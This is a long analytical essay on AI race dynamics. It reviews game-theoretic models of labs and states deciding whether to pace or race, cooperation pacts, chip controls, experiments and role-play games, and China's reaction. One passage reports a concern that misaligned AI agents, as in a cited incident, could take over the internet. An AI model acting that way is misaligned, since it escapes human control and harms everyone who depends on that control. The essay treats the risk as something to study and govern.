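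The full-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out the danger of a hostile leader. The most capable team always wins, so the outsider in the merger example cannot win however much the merger leaks. In reality, a leak that lifts the outsider from 0.5 to 0.8 would both reduce the leader's safety and improve the outsider's chance of winning. Both r and q in the expected-loss formula would rise, so the example understates the harm of leaks to anyone who fears the outsider.

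These models include no penalty for merging unless someone adds one, as in the table above. They also leave out the months two organisations would lose while combining their staff, and the chance that the partners would quarrel and separate, each knowing the other's secrets.

The racers also cannot watch one another and change their minds, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the race may change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for American officials to forecast how long the work would take, and the race had become more decisive. Partners who agree on safety rules while success still looks uncertain may therefore be most tempted to break them near the end.

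## Whether racers can hold back together over time

When developers can watch one another and change course, a company might hold back because it expects its rival to do the same, but to start racing again if the company does. Restraint could then last without a government to enforce it. One-shot models leave out this possibility because each developer in them chooses only once.

### Racing and pacing

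In the model that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, two companies choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (full speed). A company's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety is a threshold that rises at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies face a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster ends their profits for good. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety work catches up.

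A company that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two companies that are level race up to the safety threshold, then develop at speed g, the rate at which the threshold rises. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. When one company is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may race a little further, but it then gives up its lead by waiting for the other to draw level, unless it would do better by racing on.

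Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's capability grows. A company that races instead of pacing advances faster by 1 − g. If the rival's path is fixed, this extra speed makes the company's profit grow faster by (1 − g)α. If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's extra progress reduces it. The companies weigh these gains against the hazard, which in the simplest version is a constant λ above the threshold.

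If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and pacing cannot last. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these two values, both strategies are stable. Both companies would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

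The table applies the formulas with α = 2 and β = 1.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | λ below 0.9 | λ from 0.9 to 1.8 | λ above 1.8 |
| 0.5 | λ below 0.5 | λ from 0.5 to 1 | λ above 1 |
| 0.9 | λ below 0.1 | λ from 0.1 to 0.2 | λ above 0.2 |

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because a company that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. Greater danger also helps, and so does patience when the hazard rises with capability, because patient companies care more about the larger risks they would face later. Fiercer rivalry (a larger β) lowers the first border, which makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger. It leaves the second border where it is, so it doesn't remove the temptation to race against a company that is racing.

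In the middle region, a company cannot bring about restraint just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival committed to racing to catch up, and then races too, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A threat to race forever after any breach can sustain restraint. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races, but carrying it out exposes both companies to the disaster they were trying to avoid.

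Companies can also get too far above the threshold to be willing to pause. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, two companies with equal capability will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 units of capability above the threshold. Beyond that, they race on because they would lose too much growth by waiting while the danger continued. They would be more willing to hold back if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

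### Hidden models and doubtful partners

A company can use a new model internally before releasing it, and its rival may not know how capable the model is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it. A company that breaks the truce can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival then starts racing too, but the gap never closes because both are now at full speed.

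With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.9, the companies can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the lag must be shorter than about 0.09 units. The less dangerous the companies think the technology is, the sooner they need to discover cheating. If the hazard is above the upper border, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

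Fudenberg and Koh see this as a reason to place outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about public knowledge of capabilities applies less here, because the racers in their model cannot respond to what a rival does later. To support a truce, an evaluator only needs to report quickly whether a company has exceeded the agreed speed.

In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and each company learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the news is slow enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes, even when they would have stopped if they could observe each other without delay. Faster news rules this out, but each company would still prefer that the other stop first.

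In an extended version of the model, each company would stop at once if the other did, but is unsure whether its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, the companies always race to disaster. At intermediate levels, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can at first make matters worse at intermediate trust, because a company that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped has less reason to stop before it has confirmation. Even faster detection restores early stopping.

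### What a common rule would achieve

Fudenberg and Koh's models are too abstract to give a number of months or a probability of disaster. Gan gives both for three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In Gan's model, each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research and cannot change it in response to a rival, so lasting restraint has to come from a common rule.

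An extra month gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes every later stage of development less dangerous. It also adds a month of exposure to the systems that already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in risk the value of a month, measured in cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together). Labs acting together would accept another month of delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab would accept it only if the reduction were at least

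Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, κ how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 points. Discounting contributes 0.25. Another 0.5 comes from the fact that each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

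| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

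The danger has two causes: the contest between labs, and each lab's disregard for most of the hazard its own research adds. The share due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. A common rule lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest alone lowers it to 12%, which is 91% of the full reduction. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, the chance is 33%, and the common rule's further cut to 6% is 39% of the full reduction. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the hazard gives more weight to everything it gains from speed. Gan's average of the two shares is 65%.

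A smaller prize would make the race safer. If the prize were a quarter rather than half of what the labs stood to gain, the racing labs would spend about 8% of their computing power on capability and the chance of disaster would fall to 49%. This gives some support to proposals for sharing the winner's profits, such as the windfall pledge that Bova and colleagues studied.

### Where the numbers come from

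Gan takes two inputs to the calculation, the 18 months and the 75%, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan also takes from it the three companies and a judgement that a cap on risk, set with the help of outside assessors, could reduce the chance of disaster to about 40%. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability and that computing power doubles every six months. Gan also sets the size of the prize and chooses κ so that the labs race at the assumed speed.

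The value of slowing down depends most on the 40%. Gan treats it as the result of a 12-month pause before takeoff, and this assumption determines how much researchers learn about safety in a month. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even labs acting together would go as fast as they could. Someone who doubts that extra time would make AI safer therefore has no reason to accept the 6%. The common rule also maximises the labs' joint profits, which leaves out losses to the public from a disaster and to people who wait longer for the technology's benefits.

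Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of disaster under racing. A common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, and labs under the rule spend 0.72% of their computing power on capability. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first but 44% on average, so the hazard that labs impose on one another becomes the larger cause on average. A common rule still reduces the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of the 69 in the original exercise.

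### One careful lab, open research and the accord

David Sacks told worried companies to slow down without waiting for others, advice that can be tested with Gan's model. The table compares one lab's restraint with a rule that holds all three labs to the same share. Without either, the chance of disaster in the model is 75%.

| Share of computing power the careful lab spends on capability | The other two labs' response | Chance of disaster, one careful lab | Chance of disaster, common rule |
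|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab that almost stops achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction, not much less than its proportional third. That is 18 percentage points, a large reduction for one company to achieve alone, though Gan stresses how far it falls short of the common rule. The greater difficulty is that, by Gan's formula, the company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. The other labs slow down somewhat in this example, but with a smaller prize they could respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

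A voluntary pledge by all three labs would fail in this model because each lab would gain by speeding up again. That conclusion depends on the assumption that labs never respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sometimes keep such a pledge because they can see a breach and respond to it.

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also add the same fraction to everyone's speed as to everyone's danger, so each lab would face the same trade-off as an industry acting together.

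In practice, labs publish late and would keep some research private. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, and Gan does not account for this in the result. For domestic rules, the AI Futures Project suggests a narrower form of openness, in which companies devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish nearly all of that research. Companies would then gain little by disguising capability research as safety research, because competitors would get the results too. The project reserves full openness for an agreement that includes China.

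Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by hurrying. The audits could reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would spend the rest of their computing power on capability, which would offset some of the gain. If the labs kept the 25% safety share and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

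The model does not cover how well the audits work or what competitors learn from them. On Fudenberg and Koh's account, outside auditors could help companies hold back if the auditors promptly revealed each company's internal progress, but the accord does not require anyone to publish audit results.

### When the outsider keeps racing

The two players in Fudenberg and Koh's model can represent a coalition and its rival only if the coalition acts like a single company. If the rival never slows down, the coalition does best to race too in the middle region. At higher levels of danger, it gains from slowing down, but only for a time. In *Racing to Ruin*, near certainty that a rival will never stop leads to disaster. Neither model has a third player, so they don't cover two companies that could restrain each other while an outsider races.

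Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leading country and a laggard that is six months behind and keeps racing. The laggard advances through its own research at speed a and through diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, and a stays constant, the laggard draws level after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Diffusion fades as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. If diffusion is initially 3.9 times as fast as the laggard's own research, a six-month lead lasts for 12 months after the leader halts. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. To match it, the full model has to attribute 81% of the laggard's initial progress to diffusion.

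The slow common rule that worked well among the three labs now fails, because a leader that spends only 0.06% of its computing power on capability loses its lead after about 13.6 months. The table shows the results of other policies. Its last two columns differ in whether the laggard's project stops being dangerous once the leader completes the takeoff.

| Leader's policy | Shortest time the laggard ever needs to catch up a halted leader | Chance of disaster if the leader's success ends the danger | Chance of disaster if the laggard continues |
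|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months for safety research, then race | 0 | 29% | 94% |
| 5% on capability, 25% on safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| 2.5% on capability, 5% on safety | 2.9 months | 57% | 83% |
| 0.85% on capability, 5% on safety | 0 | 72% | 72% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |

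The 5% policy is close to what advocates of a coalition hope for. It halves the chance of disaster and keeps the leader ahead throughout, so the hostile rival never leads and the value of v hardly matters. Among policies that keep safety's share at 5%, the safest constant share for capability is 2.5%. A lower capability share makes the leader's own work safer but leaves the laggard's dangerous project running for longer.

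These gains depend heavily on whether the leader can end the danger from its rival. Gan suggests it might do so through some defensive intervention, but this is an assumption. If the rival continues, the 12-month pause reduces the chance of disaster by only five percentage points. A coalition that intends to use its lead for safety work therefore needs a plan for dealing with the rival's project after the coalition wins. It could also share its safety research. In one of Gan's examples, the chance of disaster falls from 90% to 35% when the rival adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

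The last two policies in the table slow the leader most when its systems are already very capable. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when the danger is greatest and better AI can help with safety research. Gan finds that slowing late lets a laggard that keeps racing nearly catch up at the most dangerous stage. The two policies make the leader's own project safer but raise the total risk above that of an open race. Amodei proposes a wait before a stronger model can improve later ones. This is similar to the last policy, so a coalition would have to check how the wait affects the rival as well as its own members.

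Bringing the laggard into the pause does little to reduce the risk if the pause is short. The chance of disaster is 27% when both countries pause for 12 months, against 29% when only the leader does. But a joint pause can last longer. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of disaster is 7% if the leader's success ends the danger, but 79% if the laggard later completes its own takeoff.

A pause becomes harder to protect the longer it lasts, however, because both countries keep adding computing power. The laggard needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it breaks the agreement at the start, but less than six if it waits two years. The leader must therefore detect cheating ever faster, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about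 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. Gan chose the monitoring costs and the value each country places on winning for illustration, so the direction of these changes matters more than the dates. The AI Futures Project's own scenario for a deal between the United States and China includes a five-year pause.

In this model, denying the laggard chips can make an agreement easier to keep. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost. But an advantage that makes the leader likely to win a renewed race makes an agreement harder to keep, because the laggard gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. If the leader expected 60% of the control in such a race instead of half, the agreement would last about three months.

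## How a rival that is shut out responds

Denying a rival chips lowers its chance of winning but may also make it more reckless. In the worked example, cutting the rival's chance of winning from 30% to 20% lowered the coalition's expected loss from 0.23 + 0.21v to 0.22 + 0.14v. But if exclusion also raises the rival's disaster risk from 30% to 60%, the loss becomes 0.28 + 0.08v, and denial helps only if v is above about 0.38. The harm is greater if a desperate rival can cause a disaster without winning, because these figures include only disasters caused by the winner.

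### When a laggard waits and when it gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that it knows how to build. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state can lower the risk by deploying a version less powerful than its best, because it understands that version better. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which measures the enmity between the states and is less than 1.

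A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the laggard's choice. Suppose the leader is certain to win if the laggard waits, or if the laggard tries to deploy its technology and nothing happens.

| Laggard's position | Enmity | Chance that acting now wins | Chance that acting now causes a disaster | Expected loss if it acts | Expected loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.6 | 5% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
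| Close behind | 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Close behind | 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Only the laggard in the middle row gambles, because it has a fair chance of winning with a technology it barely understands and hates losing enough to take the risk. A laggard that is far behind gains too little by gambling, and one that doesn't much mind losing would rather wait.

If the laggard in the middle row catches up, it can have the same 40% chance of winning with a version it understands better, which carries perhaps a 2% risk of disaster. The shared danger then falls even though the race is closer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, by contrast, a bigger lead always lets the leader be at least as careful as a smaller one would.

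In the full model, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a high chance of ending the race, whether by winning it or by causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues prove this for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress. When the product of enmity and this chance is lower, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, and a tie is more dangerous. When the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. A frightened leader can add to the danger, because it may deploy early to end the race before the laggard gambles.

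Chip controls could therefore make a rival safer or more dangerous, depending on how far back they push it. A rival that falls hopelessly behind may stop competing, but one that stays within reach may risk using whatever technology it has. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. Those countries would often prefer to reduce enmity, which never raises the risk in the model. A state that fears a hostile leader has a reason not to help its rival catch up, since the rival would then be more likely to win.

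The model's three-racer version is closer to a coalition. At intermediate levels of enmity and of the weaker technology's performance, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie. The two leaders still compete with each other, so this version doesn't show what they would gain by cooperating.

### How safer technology can invite more risk

Sharing safety research with a rival is one of the easiest ways to cooperate, but in this model a small improvement in safety can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3, and the states' choices depend on the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys its most powerful version. If that chance is above about 20%, neither state uses its most powerful version before the technology is fully safe. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it once they are level. Below about 17%, they use it at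 every stage. Lowering the chance from 18% to 16% therefore makes each attempt slightly safer but leads to many more dangerous attempts, so the overall risk rises. Further improvements below 17% do reduce the risk, because the states are already using their most powerful versions at every stage.

When enmity is higher, states take the gamble at higher levels of risk, so a given safety improvement is more likely to help. Sharing safety research is therefore least likely to backfire between bitter rivals. Gan's estimate of what a leader gains by sharing safety research leaves out the laggard's reaction, because the laggard in that model keeps racing whether or not its technology becomes safer.

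Stafford and colleagues give fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major military powers have held back from fielding them for fear of mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety could lead them to go ahead while serious risks remain. The researchers suggest that scientists might sometimes wait to share a safety method until it greatly reduces the risk, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose it instead.

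### Paying the laggard with knowledge

A leader could also give the laggard a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up research towards a transformative AI. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently.

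The leader is then certain to be first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is testing new designs. But the laggard has to accept that the leader will get the transformative AI, which may be unthinkable for a government that expects the leader to use that AI against it.

The size of the gap matters because each side must prefer the pact to a race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of overtaking the leader is too good for it to stop racing. If it is three or more behind, the leader doesn't fear it enough to share anything. Each state in this example makes a discovery in 40% of its periods of research, so two discoveries take about five periods on average.

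This narrow range appears when everyday AI advances are valuable enough to keep even a distant laggard in the race. If they are worth less, a large gap can end the race with or without a pact. If they are worth too much, no pact works, whatever the gap. High stakes can make a pact possible. When Stafford and Trager lower the harm of losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would rather race than share.

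A coalition that builds the largest lead it can could end up with no reason to keep a bargain with the laggard. The laggard would know this and might refuse to sign. Cash payments often fail for the same reason. A leader that pays without sharing knowledge pulls further ahead each year until it no longer needs to pay, so a laggard that foresees this may start racing at once. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard can still race if the leader cheats.

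The pact can sometimes hold even when the leader can't detect cheating, because the laggard may gain nothing from secret research if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are likely and damaging. When the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, the leader can still share them on a fixed schedule. But a leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

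The precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft that only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, and the final version also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances and security guarantees also helped keep the number low. They also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, while those that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

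Inspectors can tell a nuclear power station from a bomb programme more easily than they can tell ordinary AI research from research towards a transformative system. A pact on AI would need a similar dividing line, because without one, whatever the leader gave the laggard would help it build what it had promised not to build.

### An experiment with human players

In these models, racers calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people played a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online, and 340 completed the experiment, each acting as a company racing against one other participant.

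Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If the players were level, they split it.

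The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time and won had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without penalty.

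From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 58% of the time, with a rate of 64% in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general appetite for risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction.

The clearest of the other patterns found afterward was that people responded to their opponent's last move. In a version of the analysis that does not separate different recent histories, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4. That would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

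The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This estimate is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first choices. By contrast, the estimates suggest that after choosing Unsafe, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Averaged over all these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

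The effect of being ahead or behind is hard to separate from the kind of player who ends up there, partly because Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so reckless players tend to lead. The experiment did not put players behind at random, which would have separated the two. The result better supports the idea that racers copy each other's recklessness than the idea that laggards are especially reckless. If governments behave the same way, a coalition that hurries in public may provoke its rival more than one that is merely ahead.

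### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published a follow-up in which seven language models played the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

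Each model's play was also less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by eleven common patterns of play, all of which appeared among the human players. Nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but half of its games matched none of the common patterns.

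The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

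In the models tested this way, describing the executive as the most risk-loving type instead of the most cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured risk tolerance made almost no difference.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make plausible moves after losing track of who is ahead. So simulated races between language models are poor evidence of how a government would respond to exclusion, since a change in the prompt's wording can matter more than the race itself.

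### Role-playing the race

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Four teams usually played the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they chose policies and research projects, some in secret, and tried to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine had.

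Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included students, staff of AI and insurance companies, and people from think tanks. At least 39 games had some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

The teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement. The teams generally split into an American and a Chinese bloc. In "quite a few games", according to the facilitators, the trailing bloc tried to stop the leader from finishing, often with cyberattacks and sometimes with military force. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to gain control of its chip factories.

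Hendrycks and colleagues hope that attacks like these will deter a bid for dominance, but here the leader had gone ahead anyway. The facilitators saw such attacks as a likely response to any attempt to develop the most advanced AI alone. Chinese teams were more likely to use force when American companies raced each other and neglected safety. This suggests that a truce among American companies might also make the outsider less likely to use force, if it can see the truce.

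Leading teams were no more cautious than teams that were behind. Facilitators almost always offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but immediate safety concerns never led a team to accept, even though many players knew the risks well.

The facilitators also became more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states. They now think agreements protecting each government's autonomy are often necessary for a good outcome. In terms of the race models, such a guarantee lowers enmity by making defeat less terrible.

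The frequency of attacks and betrayals in the games is weak evidence of how likely they are in reality. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. They wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks, and the rules gave teams individual victory conditions. After an agreement, a facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it wished to cheat, which may have given players the idea. The games are more useful for finding moves that a planner might overlook, such as a trailing team stealing the leader's model at the last moment.

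### China's public response

China, which Amodei's plan would shut out, objected within two days of his September essay. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The day before, the state-run newspaper Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and an attempt to contain China.

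Chinese officials had objected to blocs well before the essay appeared. In June, the foreign ministry said AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, 2026). In August, it opposed American demands that countries choose between Chinese and American AI (Caixin, *Business Brief (Aug. 20)*, 2026). The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily had also criticised Anthropic's paper on the two scenarios for 2028, complaining that the company had advised Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue (*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, 2026).

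Beijing has also attached conditions to cooperation. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote on 30 August that the United States must first prove its own companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Independent evaluators working within American companies could help meet this demand if they published enough for foreigners to trust their findings.

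These statements show that China sees the chip restrictions as hostile and won't accept a safety argument for them. They aren't evidence that China will take more risks, because a government would object to being contained whether it planned to race, wait or negotiate. Eleven days after Guo's remarks, the White House announced the agreement with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, so the anger did not prevent a small step towards cooperation.

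### From players to governments

A researcher can vary one feature of a race, hold the rest constant, and establish that the feature changes people's behaviour, but can't learn from this how strongly a government would react. A player in Fernández Domingos and Han's race risked a few pounds and met an anonymous opponent once. A government has generals, regulators and companies that disagree with one another, has dealt with its rival for decades, and can spy, negotiate or threaten war.

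Their experiment also left out two relevant features. First, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster hurts everyone. This may matter less than it seems, since Stafford and colleagues get the same main results in a version of their model where a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The second omission is more serious: nobody was shut out. Both players had the same options throughout, so the experiment compares players who were ahead with players who were behind, and does not show how deliberately excluded players behave.

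A better experiment would have three players and let two share progress in some games but not others. The researcher would assign the size of the third player's disadvantage at random and make a disaster harm all three. If the outsider took more risks when the others cooperated than when it was just as far behind for ordinary reasons, exclusion itself would be making it reckless. Other groups could offer the outsider Stafford and Trager's pact, varying how far behind it was. The researcher could recruit officials and company executives as well as online volunteers, to check whether experience changes the result.

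The behavior of Chinese developers would be more direct evidence. Anthropic's count of the Chinese developers that publish safety evaluations covers only one year and does not show whether chip controls made them less careful. A useful study would measure how long each company tests its models before release, how many people work on safety and how often it delays a product, before and after each tightening of the controls. It would also compare companies that relied heavily on American chips with those that did not.

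If a company with fewer chips clearly cut its safety work, it might have done so because it felt desperate, or because it had less computing power to spare, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Reassurance would help only if the cause was desperation. Researchers could try to distinguish these causes by checking whether the company kept up precautions that need almost no computing power, such as reporting accidents or holding back a model that has failed a test. If it abandoned those too, a shortage of chips would be a poor explanation.

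## How large the lead is and whether it can be spent on caution

A coalition that slows down for safety uses up its lead over a rival that does not. Amodei accepts this as a limit on his own plan. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

Amodei would like an extra year or two for safety research. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as the one in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. His plan therefore requires a lead of many months soon.

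### How many months behind

On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a more recent Epoch comparison that put China's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the lead at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

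Others see a smaller gap. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*).

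These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a gap in test scores doesn't show how many months behind a developer is. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than China's GLM 5.2, but GLM 5.2 had matched an American model released only four months earlier (Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*). The size of the gap also depends on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He suspects that Chinese labs train towards the published tests, perhaps without meaning to.

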